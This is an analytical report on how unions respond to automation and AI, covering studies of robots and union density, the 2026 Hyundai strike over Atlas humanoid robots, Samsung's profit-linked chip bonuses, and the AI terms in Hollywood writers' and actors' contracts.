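Suppose a plant has 100 workers, of whom five retire each year, and its managers expect to need only 80 in four years, when a new machine arrives. If they can dismiss people cheaply, they will probably replace the retirees until the machine arrives and then lay off 20 people. If dismissals are expensive, they can stop hiring now and reach 80 without laying anybody off. The plant ends up the same size either way, but in the second case it shrinks sooner, and the people who lose out are the 20 it would otherwise have hired.

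*Technological Change and Unions* (Huetsch, 2024) compares the American cities where workers in routine manual jobs, the kind most exposed to automation, were most and least unionised. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people under 30 in these jobs fell by an additional 11% in the highly unionised cities, and their wages fell by an additional 9% relative to the average for such work. Total employment in these jobs also fell faster there at first, but the decline in the other cities had mostly caught up by 2020. This fits the idea that unions brought forward a decline that would have happened anyway.

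The 1980s are hard to interpret, though. Heavily unionised cities such as Detroit and Pittsburgh went through a deep recession and lost sales to foreign car and steel makers. Struggling employers usually stop hiring before they do anything else, and union contracts often require them to lay off the newest workers first. Young people in these cities could therefore have ended up with fewer jobs even if no employer had bought a robot.

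*Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) uses labour force surveys from 27 European countries and the United States for 1998 to 2019. It groups each country's workers by sex, age and education, and tracks how each group's share of industrial jobs changed as the country added robots. On average, one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a rise of about 0.7 percentage points in industry's share of employment, but the rise was smaller in countries with high union density. In those countries, more robots were associated with fewer industrial jobs for young and less educated workers, little change for older workers and more jobs for people with degrees.

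Part of this could be due to where factories moved. Many European manufacturers built robot-heavy plants in Central and Eastern Europe, where wages and union density were low, so young people there found industrial jobs for reasons that had little to do with weak unions. Among the least educated workers, about 21% had industrial jobs where unions were strong and robot numbers were barely growing, compared with 16% where unions were weak. Where robots spread fastest, both figures were around 18% or 19%, so for this group strong unions went with the loss of an earlier advantage. But workers under 35 did fall behind where unions were strong. Where robots spread fastest, they were almost twice as likely to have an industrial job in countries with weak unions.

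Fewer factory jobs did not necessarily mean more unemployment. Haapanala and colleagues found no evidence that robots and strong unions together raised unemployment among young people in particular. As robots spread, unemployment among the least educated stayed roughly constant in strongly unionised countries, at about the lowest level reached in weakly unionised ones.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) followed employment in 402 German districts from 1994 to 2014. Each additional robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for them. Workers already in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their original plant, mostly by moving into a different occupation there, but less likely to find work at another factory. Those who had to leave their plant suffered large earnings losses. About half of the net loss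 of manufacturing jobs came from young people not entering the sector. Many of them seem to have gone elsewhere, since in the districts with the most robots, more young people got university degrees and fewer completed apprenticeships.

Dauth and colleagues divided the districts by union membership in 1993 and found that robots increased the number of workers staying at their plant twice as much in the more unionised half. Haapanala and colleagues cite this as support for their view that unions put existing members first. But robots reduced the number of entrants less than a third as much in the more unionised districts as in the others, and the total loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large. If unions had saved older workers' jobs at the expense of the young, entrants should have done worse there.

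The German comparison is too imprecise to settle the matter. Both differences could be due to chance, and the researchers warn that the districts may have differed in other ways. Still, it shows that existing workers can gain without newcomers losing out. If a union gets an employer to retrain people and expand production, there may be jobs for both groups.

*Unions and Automation Risk*, a smaller study of individual workplaces, supports Huetsch. It reports that automation can increase the hiring of junior and unskilled production workers, but that unions cancel out this increase. Together with the fall in hiring at German plants with councils, this suggests that the conflict between current and future workers is real, though its size is uncertain and probably varies with the institutions involved.

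The conflict arises because current members vote on contracts and elect the union's leaders, while future workers do neither. The West Coast dockers' agreement of 1960 protected fully registered men, but much of the loss fell on casual workers and on young men whom the ports never hired. A union has some reason to care about newcomers, since it will need their dues, and it can protect their jobs by agreeing to a lower starting wage. If the firm in the first example paid new workers $28, it would not replace them with a $30 machine, but they would have to accept lower pay to keep their jobs while older colleagues kept the full $35.

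There is also a case for protecting older workers first. Findeisen and colleagues found that younger workers displaced by automation moved smoothly into new jobs, while older ones were more likely to stay unemployed. School-leavers can choose a different occupation before they have spent decades learning one. Huetsch modelled these effects, expressing each as the permanent change in consumption that would be equally good or bad for the worker. In the model, high unionisation reduced older workers' losses from automation in the affected occupations by up to 4% of consumption, and increased entrants' losses by up to 2% of consumption. These are maximums for particular age groups, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the net effect. The entrants' figure also leaves out people who chose other occupations, where wages fell because more workers were competing for the jobs.

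### Entry-level hiring and AI

It is too early to say whether AI produces the same pattern. The comparison of younger and older Americans mentioned in the section on robots found that young workers had lost more ground in AI-exposed industries where union membership was higher. Huetsch's account would predict this if employers expect AI to improve and want to avoid layoffs later, but the comparison can't show that unions were the cause.

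Unions also have so few members in American finance and computing that they can hardly be the main reason for any fall in graduate hiring there. Even an employer who is free to dismiss people may prefer to cut jobs by not replacing those who leave, since layoffs require severance pay and upset the remaining staff. AI may also be better at the simple tasks firms used to give beginners than at work that requires experience. To measure the effect of unions, researchers would have to compare unionised and non-unionised employers that have similar uses for AI, and count new hires separately from departures.

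MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* reports that people under 30 benefited more than any other age group from the new occupations that technology created, and that the advantage lasted. Americans who were in a new line of work in 1940 were 2.5 times as likely as the general population to be in one in 1950. If AI creates enough new occupations, they could help people now entering the workforce as service jobs helped young Germans, but a union contract at an existing employer can do little to create those occupations.

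## Disputes over robots and chip profits in South Korea in 2026

Most research on robots and unions covers machines that employers have already installed. The union at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, began bargaining over humanoid robots about two years before the first ones were due to start factory work in the United States. Its members struck in the summer of 2026 and won a good deal of money but little control over the robots. That spring, workers at Samsung Electronics had threatened to strike over another effect of AI, their employer's enormous profits from memory chips.

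### Hyundai's plan and the union's demands

Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the humanoid robot Atlas. In January 2026 Hyundai announced that it would mass-produce humanoid robots and use them in its factories from 2028, as Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) reported. The first were to go to its plant near Savannah, Georgia. The group later said it planned to use about 25,000 Atlas robots across Hyundai and Kia production lines worldwide, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*. The robots would start by sorting parts into the order needed for assembly. By 2030 they were to begin assembling parts, and later to take on heavy and repetitive jobs.

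Investors liked the plan, and Hyundai's shares rose to record highs, but the union objected. In a letter to members that January, quoted in Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), it predicted "employment shocks" and said that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without its agreement.

The Georgia plant gave Korean workers some idea of what to expect. According to the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026), it started production with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, or roughly one robot for every two people, compared with about one for every seven in a traditional car factory. Hyundai planned to raise the plant's capacity to 500,000 cars a year by 2028, and the union feared that production, investment and hiring would move there from Korea. Even a veto over robots in Korean factories would not prevent that,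 because the union has no say in how Hyundai runs the Georgia plant.

When annual pay talks opened in May, the union demanded "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). It also wanted 30% of the previous year's net profit as a bonus, which would have cost more than 3 trillion won (about $2 billion).

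Two of its other demands had less obvious links to robots. One was a fixed monthly salary for some workers whose pay depended on their hours, which would keep their pay from falling if robots took over some of their work. For example, someone who earned 20,000 won an hour for 40 hours a week and 30,000 won an hour for ten hours of overtime would make 1.1 million won a week. If robots took over the overtime work, weekly pay would fall 27% to 800,000 won, even though nobody had lost a job.

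The other was a rise in the retirement age from 60 to 65. Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, suggests that the union expected Hyundai to shrink its workforce by not replacing retirees, since mass layoffs would be harder. More than 2,000 production workers reach retirement age each year. If Hyundai raised the age to 65 all at once, more than 10,000 workers who would otherwise have left over the following five years could stay on.

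### Sixty hours of strikes

In late June more than 86% of the union's members voted for a strike. For three days from July 13, they left work two hours early on each shift. More partial strikes followed, and on August 21 both shifts stopped for the full eight hours at the plants in Ulsan, Jeonju and Asan, in the union's first full-day strike in ten years. About 39,000 workers took part that day, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor workers stage full-scale strike over wage disputes* (2026).

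Each member stopped work for 60 hours in total, so the production lines, which run two shifts, lost about 120 hours. Industry estimates put the lost output at about 55,200 vehicles and the lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion), or roughly 42 million won a vehicle. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* puts the loss at more than 1 trillion won. If the loss were close to that amount, it would come to only about 18 million won a vehicle, so the higher estimate fits the vehicle count better. Both figures overstate the harm to Hyundai because they measure sales, not profit, and the company planned to make up some of the lost production later in the year.

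The strikes nevertheless showed how much Hyundai still needed these workers. Its Korean factories already had many robots, but the lines could not run without people (in the bargaining model's terms, *a* was still low). The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) complains that the union kept members at work for most of the dispute to limit the effect on the company. A longer stoppage might have won more. But stopping for a few hours at a time also limited members' lost pay, and the loss of 55,200 vehicles was large for about a week and a half of each worker's time.

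### What the union won

The two sides reached a tentative agreement on August 25, 111 days after their first meeting. The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026) lists most of the terms, including those that management refused or postponed.

| Issue | What the union wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won more |
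| Performance bonus | 30% of the previous year's net profit | Four months' base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Retirement age | 65 | A rise from 60 once the law changes |
| Fixed monthly salary | Introduction for some workers | Talks in the medium to long term |
| Dismissed members | Reinstatement | Refused |
| Robots and AI | Guaranteed employment and conditions | Information and talks |

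Hyundai also promised to hire 500 production workers and dropped ten legal actions seeking 21.17 billion won in damages from the union. It put off a separate dispute over regular bonuses until the 2027 negotiations.

The union valued the package at 40.84 million won (about $30,000) per member. Across nearly 40,000 members, that is about 1.6 trillion won, roughly half of what the demand for 30% of net profit alone would have cost. The strikes probably accounted for part of the gain. In mid-July Hyundai was offering 89,000 won a month, three and a half months' pay, 10 million won and the same 15 shares. Six weeks later it had added 11,000 won a month, another half-month's pay and 2.7 million won.

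The union made much less progress on robots. Hyundai agreed to share its plans for new businesses and technologies and to respond to changes in the industry jointly with the union. *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes a commitment to discuss employment when Hyundai rolls out new businesses. Reuters had seen the text. The union did not get the veto it had claimed in January or the job guarantee it had asked for in May. The reported terms also do not include a waiting period for new equipment like the one East Coast dockers have.

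Advance information could still be useful because the union negotiates with Hyundai every year. It can raise a particular robot in the next round, while its members can still stop production by striking. But it would have to win any protection in those talks, by striking again if necessary.

The promise to hire 500 people is more concrete. In *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 권 and 황 (2026) describe the agreement as a trade in which the company got automation and the union got jobs. That description overstates the union's gain. Hyundai will hire 200 people in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028, while more than 4,000 production workers are likely to retire over those two years. Unless it also hires others, its production workforce will shrink by about 3,500 without layoffs, equivalent to almost 9% of the union's membership. The people who lose out would be potential recruits,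 as at the German plants with works councils.

A higher retirement age would slow this decline, but Hyundai agreed to raise the age only if the law changes, in which case it would presumably have to do so anyway. Its actual concession was agreeing not to extend the "wage peak" system, under which older workers' pay falls in the years before they retire.

Members approved the deal on August 31. Of the 31,166 who voted, 19,183 (61.55%) were in favour and 11,914 were against, according to 최 (2026) in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*. Another 8,472 members did not vote, so those in favour made up 48.4% of the whole membership. The World Socialist Web Site reasonably treats the result as evidence of significant opposition, but the count can't show whether opponents wanted more money or more protection from robots.

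According to the vote count, the union had 39,638 members at the time. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* overstates the membership about tenfold when it refers to a "400,000-member union".

Hyundai has since pressed on with Atlas in ways that do not require the Korean union's consent. In September it began full operations at a centre in Georgia where the robots practise factory tasks, and it plans to make the centre about ten times larger in 2027. *Hyundai creates RX team to accelerate Atlas humanoid robot production* (Tsai, 2026) reports that in October the company set up a team to oversee its robotics strategy as it accelerated plans to make and sell Atlas. In November, *현대차 아틀라스, 반도체 공장 간다···로봇 사업 외연 확장* (권, 2026) reported that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries would test Atlas from 2027.

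### Whether it was a strike against robots

The Wall Street Journal called the July stoppage "the car industry's first factory stoppage addressing humanoid robots", a description that Semafor's *Hyundai workers in South Korea strike over humanoids* (2026) and others repeated. Some Korean coverage went further. An account republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said the union had struck to oppose the introduction of Atlas, and that this was a first for the car industry.

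Hyundai rejected this in a statement to the technology site Ars Technica, excerpted in Slashdot's *Hyundai Claims Humanoid Robot Plan Is Not Part of Talks*. The company said its robot plans were not part of the negotiations and that the union's demands were about pay and related issues.

There is good evidence that robots were on the union's agenda. Its demands in June included job guarantees related to AI. One of its negotiators, Byun Jun-hwan, told the Wall Street Journal that the robot plan was a sticking point and that workers needed "safeguards in place". The August agreement covered robotics, which suggests the subject was part of the talks. Hyundai's denial may have been true in a narrower sense. The company had set no date for using Atlas in Korea, so there was no Korean deployment to negotiate over, and one of its officials said in July that the two sides had already agreed to research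 the matter jointly.

But the dispute was mainly about pay, bonuses, the retirement age and dismissed workers, according to Korean reports of the settlement. The union also called off its strikes after Hyundai had improved its pay offer and given only modest assurances on robots. Workers therefore struck mainly over pay, though they also wanted terms for the robots' arrival. The Journal's word "addressing" is accurate, but the claim that they struck to keep Atlas out is not.

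How people classify such disputes could matter in future. A South Korean labour law that took effect in 2026 allows collective bargaining over company decisions that could substantially change working conditions, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*. A plan to put Atlas on the line at Ulsan would seem to qualify. Hyundai has said it would discuss any expansion beyond Georgia with workers' representatives.

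### Samsung's bonus agreement

Samsung's workers did not object to AI itself. AI systems need large amounts of memory, and Samsung is the world's leading maker of memory chips. Its rival SK hynix had begun putting 10% of its annual operating profit into staff bonuses, and its workers received record payouts as demand from AI companies lifted profits. Samsung's workers took notice, and membership of what became the company's largest union grew from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). That was more than half of Samsung's employees in Korea.

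The union called an 18-day strike for late May. After mediation by a regional labour official failed, the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, personally joined the negotiations, which ministers very rarely do for a single company. The two sides signed a deal on May 20, about eight hours before the deadline. Kim's intervention did not set the workers back, because he helped broker a deal rather than having the strike suspended, the way Richard Nixon did with the West Coast dock strike.

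The deal set the bonus pool at between 11.5% and 12% of operating profit, with no upper limit. In return, the union accepted that Samsung would pay bonuses only if the business met performance targets, and would pay them in shares that employees had to hold for a period before selling. *성과급 갈등, 현금 아닌 자사주로 풀어…삼성전자, 대기업 보상체계 새 기준 던지나* (류, 2026) describes the central element, a special bonus for the semiconductor business, as a permanent scheme paid entirely in shares. Members approved the deal in a vote held between May 22 and 27. Pearl cites a Yonhap news agency estimate that it was worth almost $400,000 to each worker at Samsung's memory operations, about 13 times the union's valuation of the later deal at Hyundai.

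The money was spread very unevenly. Chip workers stood to receive up to 100 times as much as smartphone workers, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026), and members began to leave the union. 김 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 초기업노조 결국 '과반' 지위 잃어…2·3 노조는 세불리기* that by June 4 the union was down to 58,270 members, about 45% of Samsung's 128,881 employees. Two rival unions had each grown to more than 20,000 members. The union had lost nearly a quarter of its members in about two weeks over the biggest pay deal in its short history.

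The chip workers were divided too, since some of their units make losses while the memory business booms. In October, 81% of voting union members backed a demand to change the bonus scheme's penalty for loss-making units. The union plans to raise this in the 2027 negotiations, according to *삼성전자 초기업노조, DS '적자 패널티' 개선안 가결⋯찬성률 81%* (황, 2026). It must first win the right to represent Samsung's workers in those talks through a selection process due in December.

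Bargaining at SK hynix in 2026 was partly about how to divide the bonus between cash and shares. Production workers rejected a 60–40 split, then approved an even one with 57% of the vote (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). Samsung's chip workers had already accepted shares for their entire special bonus.

Profit-linked bonuses may remain rare in Korea. Nam (2026), in *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*, doubted that they would become the norm, and Hyundai's settlement two weeks later supported that view. The chip deals had raised expectations at Hyundai, but its workers got a fixed bonus for the year and no permanent claim on profits. Hyundai also had less to share, as its operating profit had fallen 30.8% in the first quarter after the United States imposed tariffs.

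### Protecting jobs and sharing profits

Samsung's union asked for a share of profits the company was already making. Hyundai's union wanted a share of profits too, along with a promise about robots that might not reach Korea for years. Employers have more reason to resist such a promise. If the Atlas robots turn out to be very good, guaranteeing every job could cost Hyundai far more than any bonus it was discussing in 2026. The union would also have trouble enforcing the promise later if robots had made its strikes less damaging, whereas members can keep a bonus whatever happens to their bargaining power.

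A share of profits, however, does not protect anyone's job. Suppose a company with ten workers makes a profit of 1,000 and puts 12% of it into bonuses, so each worker gets 12. It then buys robots, cuts five jobs and makes 1,100. The bonus pool rises to 132, so each remaining worker gets 26.4, while the five who lost their jobs get nothing. With a fixed percentage, workers who are confident of keeping their jobs can gain from having fewer colleagues, which may make them less willing to strike over job cuts. The exodus of phone workers from Samsung's union shows how quickly unequal bonuses can divide a union's members, even when nobody has been replaced.

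Paying the bonus in shares changes this somewhat, because workers who keep their shares after losing their jobs still gain if robots make the company more profitable. For example, the plan that alarmed Hyundai's workers also made its shareholders richer, as the share price reached a record in January. But Hyundai's 15 shares were only part of a package worth about a year's base pay, and they could not replace years of lost wages. Proposals for worker ownership would need to give people far larger stakes to do that.

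Pearl wonders whether Hyundai's union was too quick to assume that the robots would work. He writes that it was "negotiating terms of surrender before a battle has started" and might have done better to wait and see how Atlas performed in Georgia. Waiting would have been risky, because a successful trial would have weakened the union's bargaining position. The union also gave up little by raising the issue early. It accepted that robotics was essential to the company's future, but that does not commit it to accepting any particular robot, and it can return to the subject in 2027, a year before Atlas is due to start work in Georgia.

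## Hollywood writers and actors, 2023 to 2026

Hyundai's workers got little more than information and talks about robots. Hollywood's writers and actors had already won much more detailed rules on AI by striking for months in 2023, and they extended those rules in 2026 without a strike. Most of the rules require studios to get consent or to pay roughly what they would have paid without AI, but the rules don't require studios to keep making as many films and series.

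### Why the studios had to bargain

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, both negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios as a group. A studio that accepts limits on AI therefore knows its main rivals have accepted the same ones.

Studios also can't replace these workers quickly. They can't easily recast the lead of a half-filmed series, and few people outside the writers' guild have experience writing a series. Extras are much easier to replace, but the same contract covers them, so they benefit when the stars refuse to work.

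Even so, a Hollywood strike takes a long time to hurt studios, because they can keep selling old films and collecting streaming subscriptions. In the bargaining model, *a* starts high and falls as the supply of new releases runs out. The writers walked out in May 2023 and settled in late September. The actors were on strike for 118 days, according to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023).

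TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* explains that studios dislike agreeing to terms for technology they have not yet used, and that this led to the impasse over AI in 2023. It was a good time for the unions to insist on terms, because ChatGPT had come out only months earlier and no studio could have used AI to keep production going during a strike.

### The writers' terms of 2023

Under the writers' agreement, AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for writers' work. This matters most for pay. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a first draft and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without this rule, it could generate a poor draft with software, hire a writer to fix it and call the job a rewrite, saving $60,000. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members, explains that the studio must treat the person it hires as the script's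 first writer and pay the full $100,000.

The same rule protects writers' credit. Studios can't count AI text as source material, which would reduce the writer's credit and therefore their residuals, the payments writers receive when a studio reuses their work. Writers also can't lose "separated rights", such as payments for sequels, because of AI text. But the rule covers only AI text that nobody has published or exploited before, so a studio might still be able to treat a published AI-written novel as source material.

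A studio must also tell writers if anything it gives them contains AI-generated text. Otherwise the pay rule would be hard to enforce, because a writer who thought a person had written the draft would not know to claim the higher fee.

Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to. This protection may weaken as the tools improve. If some writers use AI to deliver in two weeks what takes others six, a studio can hire the faster ones.

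### Digital replicas of actors

A digital replica is a computer-generated copy of an actor's voice or likeness, which a studio can use in scenes the actor never performed. Under the 2023 contract, a studio must give an actor 48 hours' notice before making a replica with the actor's participation. It must also get the actor's consent in a separately signed or initialled statement, and give a reasonably specific description of any use it wants the actor to approve.

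If the studio uses the replica in the same film, it generally pays for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. For example, if an actor earns $2,000 a day and the replica's scenes would have taken three days to film, the studio owes $6,000, the same as if the actor had come to the set. It can still save on sets and crew. The studio estimates the number of days itself, but must do so in good faith. It owes nothing extra if the actor also appeared in the scene in person or if the agreed fee already covered the work. The studio needs separate consent to use the replica in a different film, and must pay at least the minimum daily rate.

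Similar consent rules apply to extras, except for "tiling", in which a studio copies footage of a small group to fill out a crowd. SAG-AFTRA also got the studios to put more extras' positions on the West Coast under its contract, and expected this to add 10,700 days of covered work a year. Some of those days may have gone to extras who would otherwise have worked without union terms, so the figure doesn't measure new jobs.

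The contract had weaker rules for synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that look like real people but not like anyone in particular. A studio that wanted to use one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any". It needed an actor's consent only if it had named that actor in its instructions to the AI and the result had one of the actor's recognisable features, such as their nose.

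### Training on scripts and performances

Neither union's 2023 agreement settled whether companies could use its members' past work to train AI models. The writers' agreement reserved both sides' legal rights, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, got only a promise of regular talks.

The studios own the copyright in writers' scripts, so the guild wants them to take action against AI companies that copy scripts without permission. If the studios sell permission instead, the guild wants a share of the money. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven entertainment companies, urging them to stop the copying, which it called theft.

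In 2026 the writers won a contract term that requires a studio to notify their guild in writing when it licenses scripts for AI training, and to discuss the licence on request, "including remuneration, if any" (WGA, 2026). The duty applies only if the buyer is an unaffiliated company, pays for the licence and is training a commercial system open to the public. A studio that trains a model for its own use doesn't have to give this notice, though the guild can ask about its plans at meetings held at least twice a year.

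The studios did not promise to pay writers, though the guild's guide for members could easily be read that way because it describes the duty as written notice "including any remuneration for writers". Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) reports that the studios rejected the guild's demand for compensation and remain free to use scripts for training. SAG-AFTRA accepted an almost identical clause for performances.

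The usefulness of these clauses depends partly on the courts. In October 2026 both unions joined a brief supporting the New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI. If AI companies need permission to train on copyrighted work, studios will have valuable licences to sell, and the notices will help the unions work out what to demand in their next negotiations. Otherwise, studios may sell few licences and have little to report.

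### The 2026 agreements

The writers reached a deal on April 4, about three weeks after talks began, according to the Associated Press' *Screenwriters overwhelmingly approve a 4-year contract with Hollywood studios* (2026). The WGA (2026) announced that members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38% in favour. In its summary of the deal, the WGA lists only one addition on AI, the notice about training licences, and says that all the 2023 protections remain.

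The guild's priority was its health insurance fund, for which it won a projected $280 million in new contributions from the studios. In return it accepted a contract of four years instead of the usual three, as WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains. The AI terms will therefore stand until May 2030. That preserves the existing protections for an extra year, but writers must also wait longer for a chance to strike for better ones, whereas Hyundai's union can raise the issue of robots again every year.

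Actors approved their own four-year deal on June 4, with 91.42% in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that only 19.3% of eligible members voted, so about 17.6% of eligible members voted for the deal. Dalton (2026) notes in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that everyone expected approval and that a strike never seemed likely. The low turnout may therefore mean only that members thought their votes would make no difference.

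The actors gained more on AI than the writers did. The table draws on the 2023 booklet and on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which reproduces much of the detail.

| Subject | 2023 terms | 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from film footage without a scan | Definition required the actor's physical participation | Same protections as for a scanned replica |
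| Replica the studio did not create itself | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | At least the minimum daily rate, plus any residuals due |
| Replica used to dub a film into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Replica used during a strike | No express ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
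| Synthetic in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Must also bring "significant additional value" |
| Licences to train AI on performances | Regular talks about payment | Notice and talks about particular licences |

The strike clause directly protects the union's bargaining power, because finishing films with replicas during a strike would raise *a*. But the clause covers only replicas, so it would not stop a studio from using synthetics.

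### Synthetic performers and the "Tilly tax"

SAG-AFTRA had wanted a stronger rule on synthetic performers. During the talks, Swezey (2026) reported in *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* that the union sought a charge named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". According to TheWrap, the union was expected to propose that a studio using a synthetic performer pay into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. The studios refused, and two studio sources told TheWrap that they considered such uses hypothetical.

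Instead, the studios agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. The studio has to notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. If it breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that are not limited to what an actor would have earned.

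Removing that limit could make it unprofitable for a studio to replace an actor with a synthetic performer. Suppose the actor would cost $20,000 and the synthetic costs $2,000, so the studio saves $18,000. If the union won half of such cases and damages could not exceed the actor's pay, the studio would pay $10,000 on average and still be $8,000 ahead. If arbitrators awarded $50,000, it would pay $25,000 on average and lose $7,000. With a Tilly tax, the synthetic would cost $22,000 in total, so the studio would save nothing on pay and the union would not have to win a case. SAG-AFTRA got closer to this in its 2025 contract for advertisements, which the union said in its announcement removes the economic advantages of synthetics.

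The contract does not define "significant additional value", and nobody yet knows how an arbitrator would interpret it or what damages they would award. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty "is itself a deterrent". He also expects negotiation and arbitration to take about a month, which could disrupt a shooting schedule. But the uncertainty can also hurt the union, because if the first arbitrator accepted a weak justification, other studios would probably use it.

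The comparison with replicas also has a drawback. It encourages studios to use a replica instead of a synthetic, which ensures that a real actor consents and gets paid, but one actor can license a replica for many small parts in the same week. Ten parts that would have given ten actors a day's work each could all go to one actor's replica. That actor would earn at least ten days' pay, and the other nine would get nothing.

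### Cases and disputes so far

Studios do not seem to have replaced writers with AI on any large scale. The guild met every major studio individually after the 2023 agreement. Before the 2026 talks, its magazine, *Written By*, reported seeing no evidence of studios generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on AI-generated material, but the guild depends partly on what studios choose to disclose. The pay rule may not be the main reason studios have kept using writers. Early models wrote poor scripts, and the US Copyright Office does not register works without a human author, so a studio might struggle to stop others from copying a machine-written film.

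Tilly Norwood, the best-known synthetic performer, also found little work at first. Particle6, a London studio, launched the character in the autumn of 2025, but by July 2026 nobody had cast it in a film, according to Reuters' *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026). The stronger rules can't explain this, because they took effect only that month. Hostility within the industry may have contributed. Pierrepont (2026), in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*, reports that the actress Natasha Lyonne wanted the unions to boycott any agency that worked with an AI actor.

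Particle6 has since announced that Norwood will star in *Misaligned*, a comedy-drama. The character is an AI with "no real body", so the film is a poor test of rules about human roles. Crabtree-Ireland gives a synthetic character as an example of why a producer might want a synthetic performer. The union's contract also binds only producers who have signed it. Norwood's creator says in CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* that Norwood creates work for creative people and takes none from actors. She has an obvious interest in saying so, and a film can employ more technicians but fewer actors.

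Synthetic performers may spread first in cheaper work. Pierrepont names advertising, short videos and low-budget productions as places where producers might use them to replace some supporting actors or extras. The actors' 2026 contract gives the union little power over "micro-dramas", a growing format made for phones. If studios start producing micro-dramas regularly, the union can ask for talks, but if those fail it can only publish recommendations for actors negotiating on their own.

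No arbitration ruling under the film and television AI clauses appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of compliance, since the meetings are confidential and the new synthetics rule was only five months old. Disputes elsewhere suggest how such cases might go. The National Law Review's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025) describes a charge that SAG-AFTRA filed in May 2025 against a subsidiary of Epic Games for using an AI-generated Darth Vader voice in *Fortnite* without bargaining first. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* reports that the Politico journalists who forced their employer to withdraw AI tools relied on a clause requiring 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining. Their success shows that a union can enforce a duty to notify and bargain even without a veto.

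### Fewer productions and fewer jobs

Hollywood has lost jobs since 2023, but it is hard to say how many AI eliminated. Suppose studios employ 800 writers, eight on each of 100 series. If they cut back to 70 series and keep eight writers on each, 240 jobs disappear. If they keep making 100 series but AI lets them manage with six writers on each, 200 jobs disappear. To distinguish job losses caused by fewer series from those caused by AI, researchers would need to count both productions and the people working on each. They would also need a baseline other than 2023, because the strikes stopped production for much of that year.

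The guild attributes its members' lost jobs to "industry contraction". Its contract summary gives no figures for the losses and does not attribute them to AI. The contraction has also strained the health fund, because fewer writers are working and more are relying on coverage they earned earlier. Under the 2026 deal, the annual earnings a writer needs to qualify for insurance will rise from $46,759 to $53,773 in July 2027, and members will pay more towards their care. Actors face similar trouble. The World Socialist Web Site's *SAG-AFTRA bureaucracy purges the rank-and-file* (2026), a hostile account of the union's leadership, says the union removed hundreds of members over unpaid dues amid mass layoffs.

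AI could still contribute to the contraction indirectly. If viewers spend more time on AI-generated videos made outside Hollywood, studios may commission fewer series. Rules about how studios use AI would not prevent these job losses, which would look like the result of weak demand.

Critics therefore find the agreements too limited, saying they regulate how studios use AI but not how many people studios employ. The law firm Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, written for employers, likewise describes the 2026 agreements as focusing on how AI use "will be governed". Crabtree-Ireland acknowledges that many actors fear a severe loss of work if studios adopt replicas and synthetics on a large scale. The union responds that its rules make replacing actors expensive and risky enough to confine synthetics to a handful of unusual cases.

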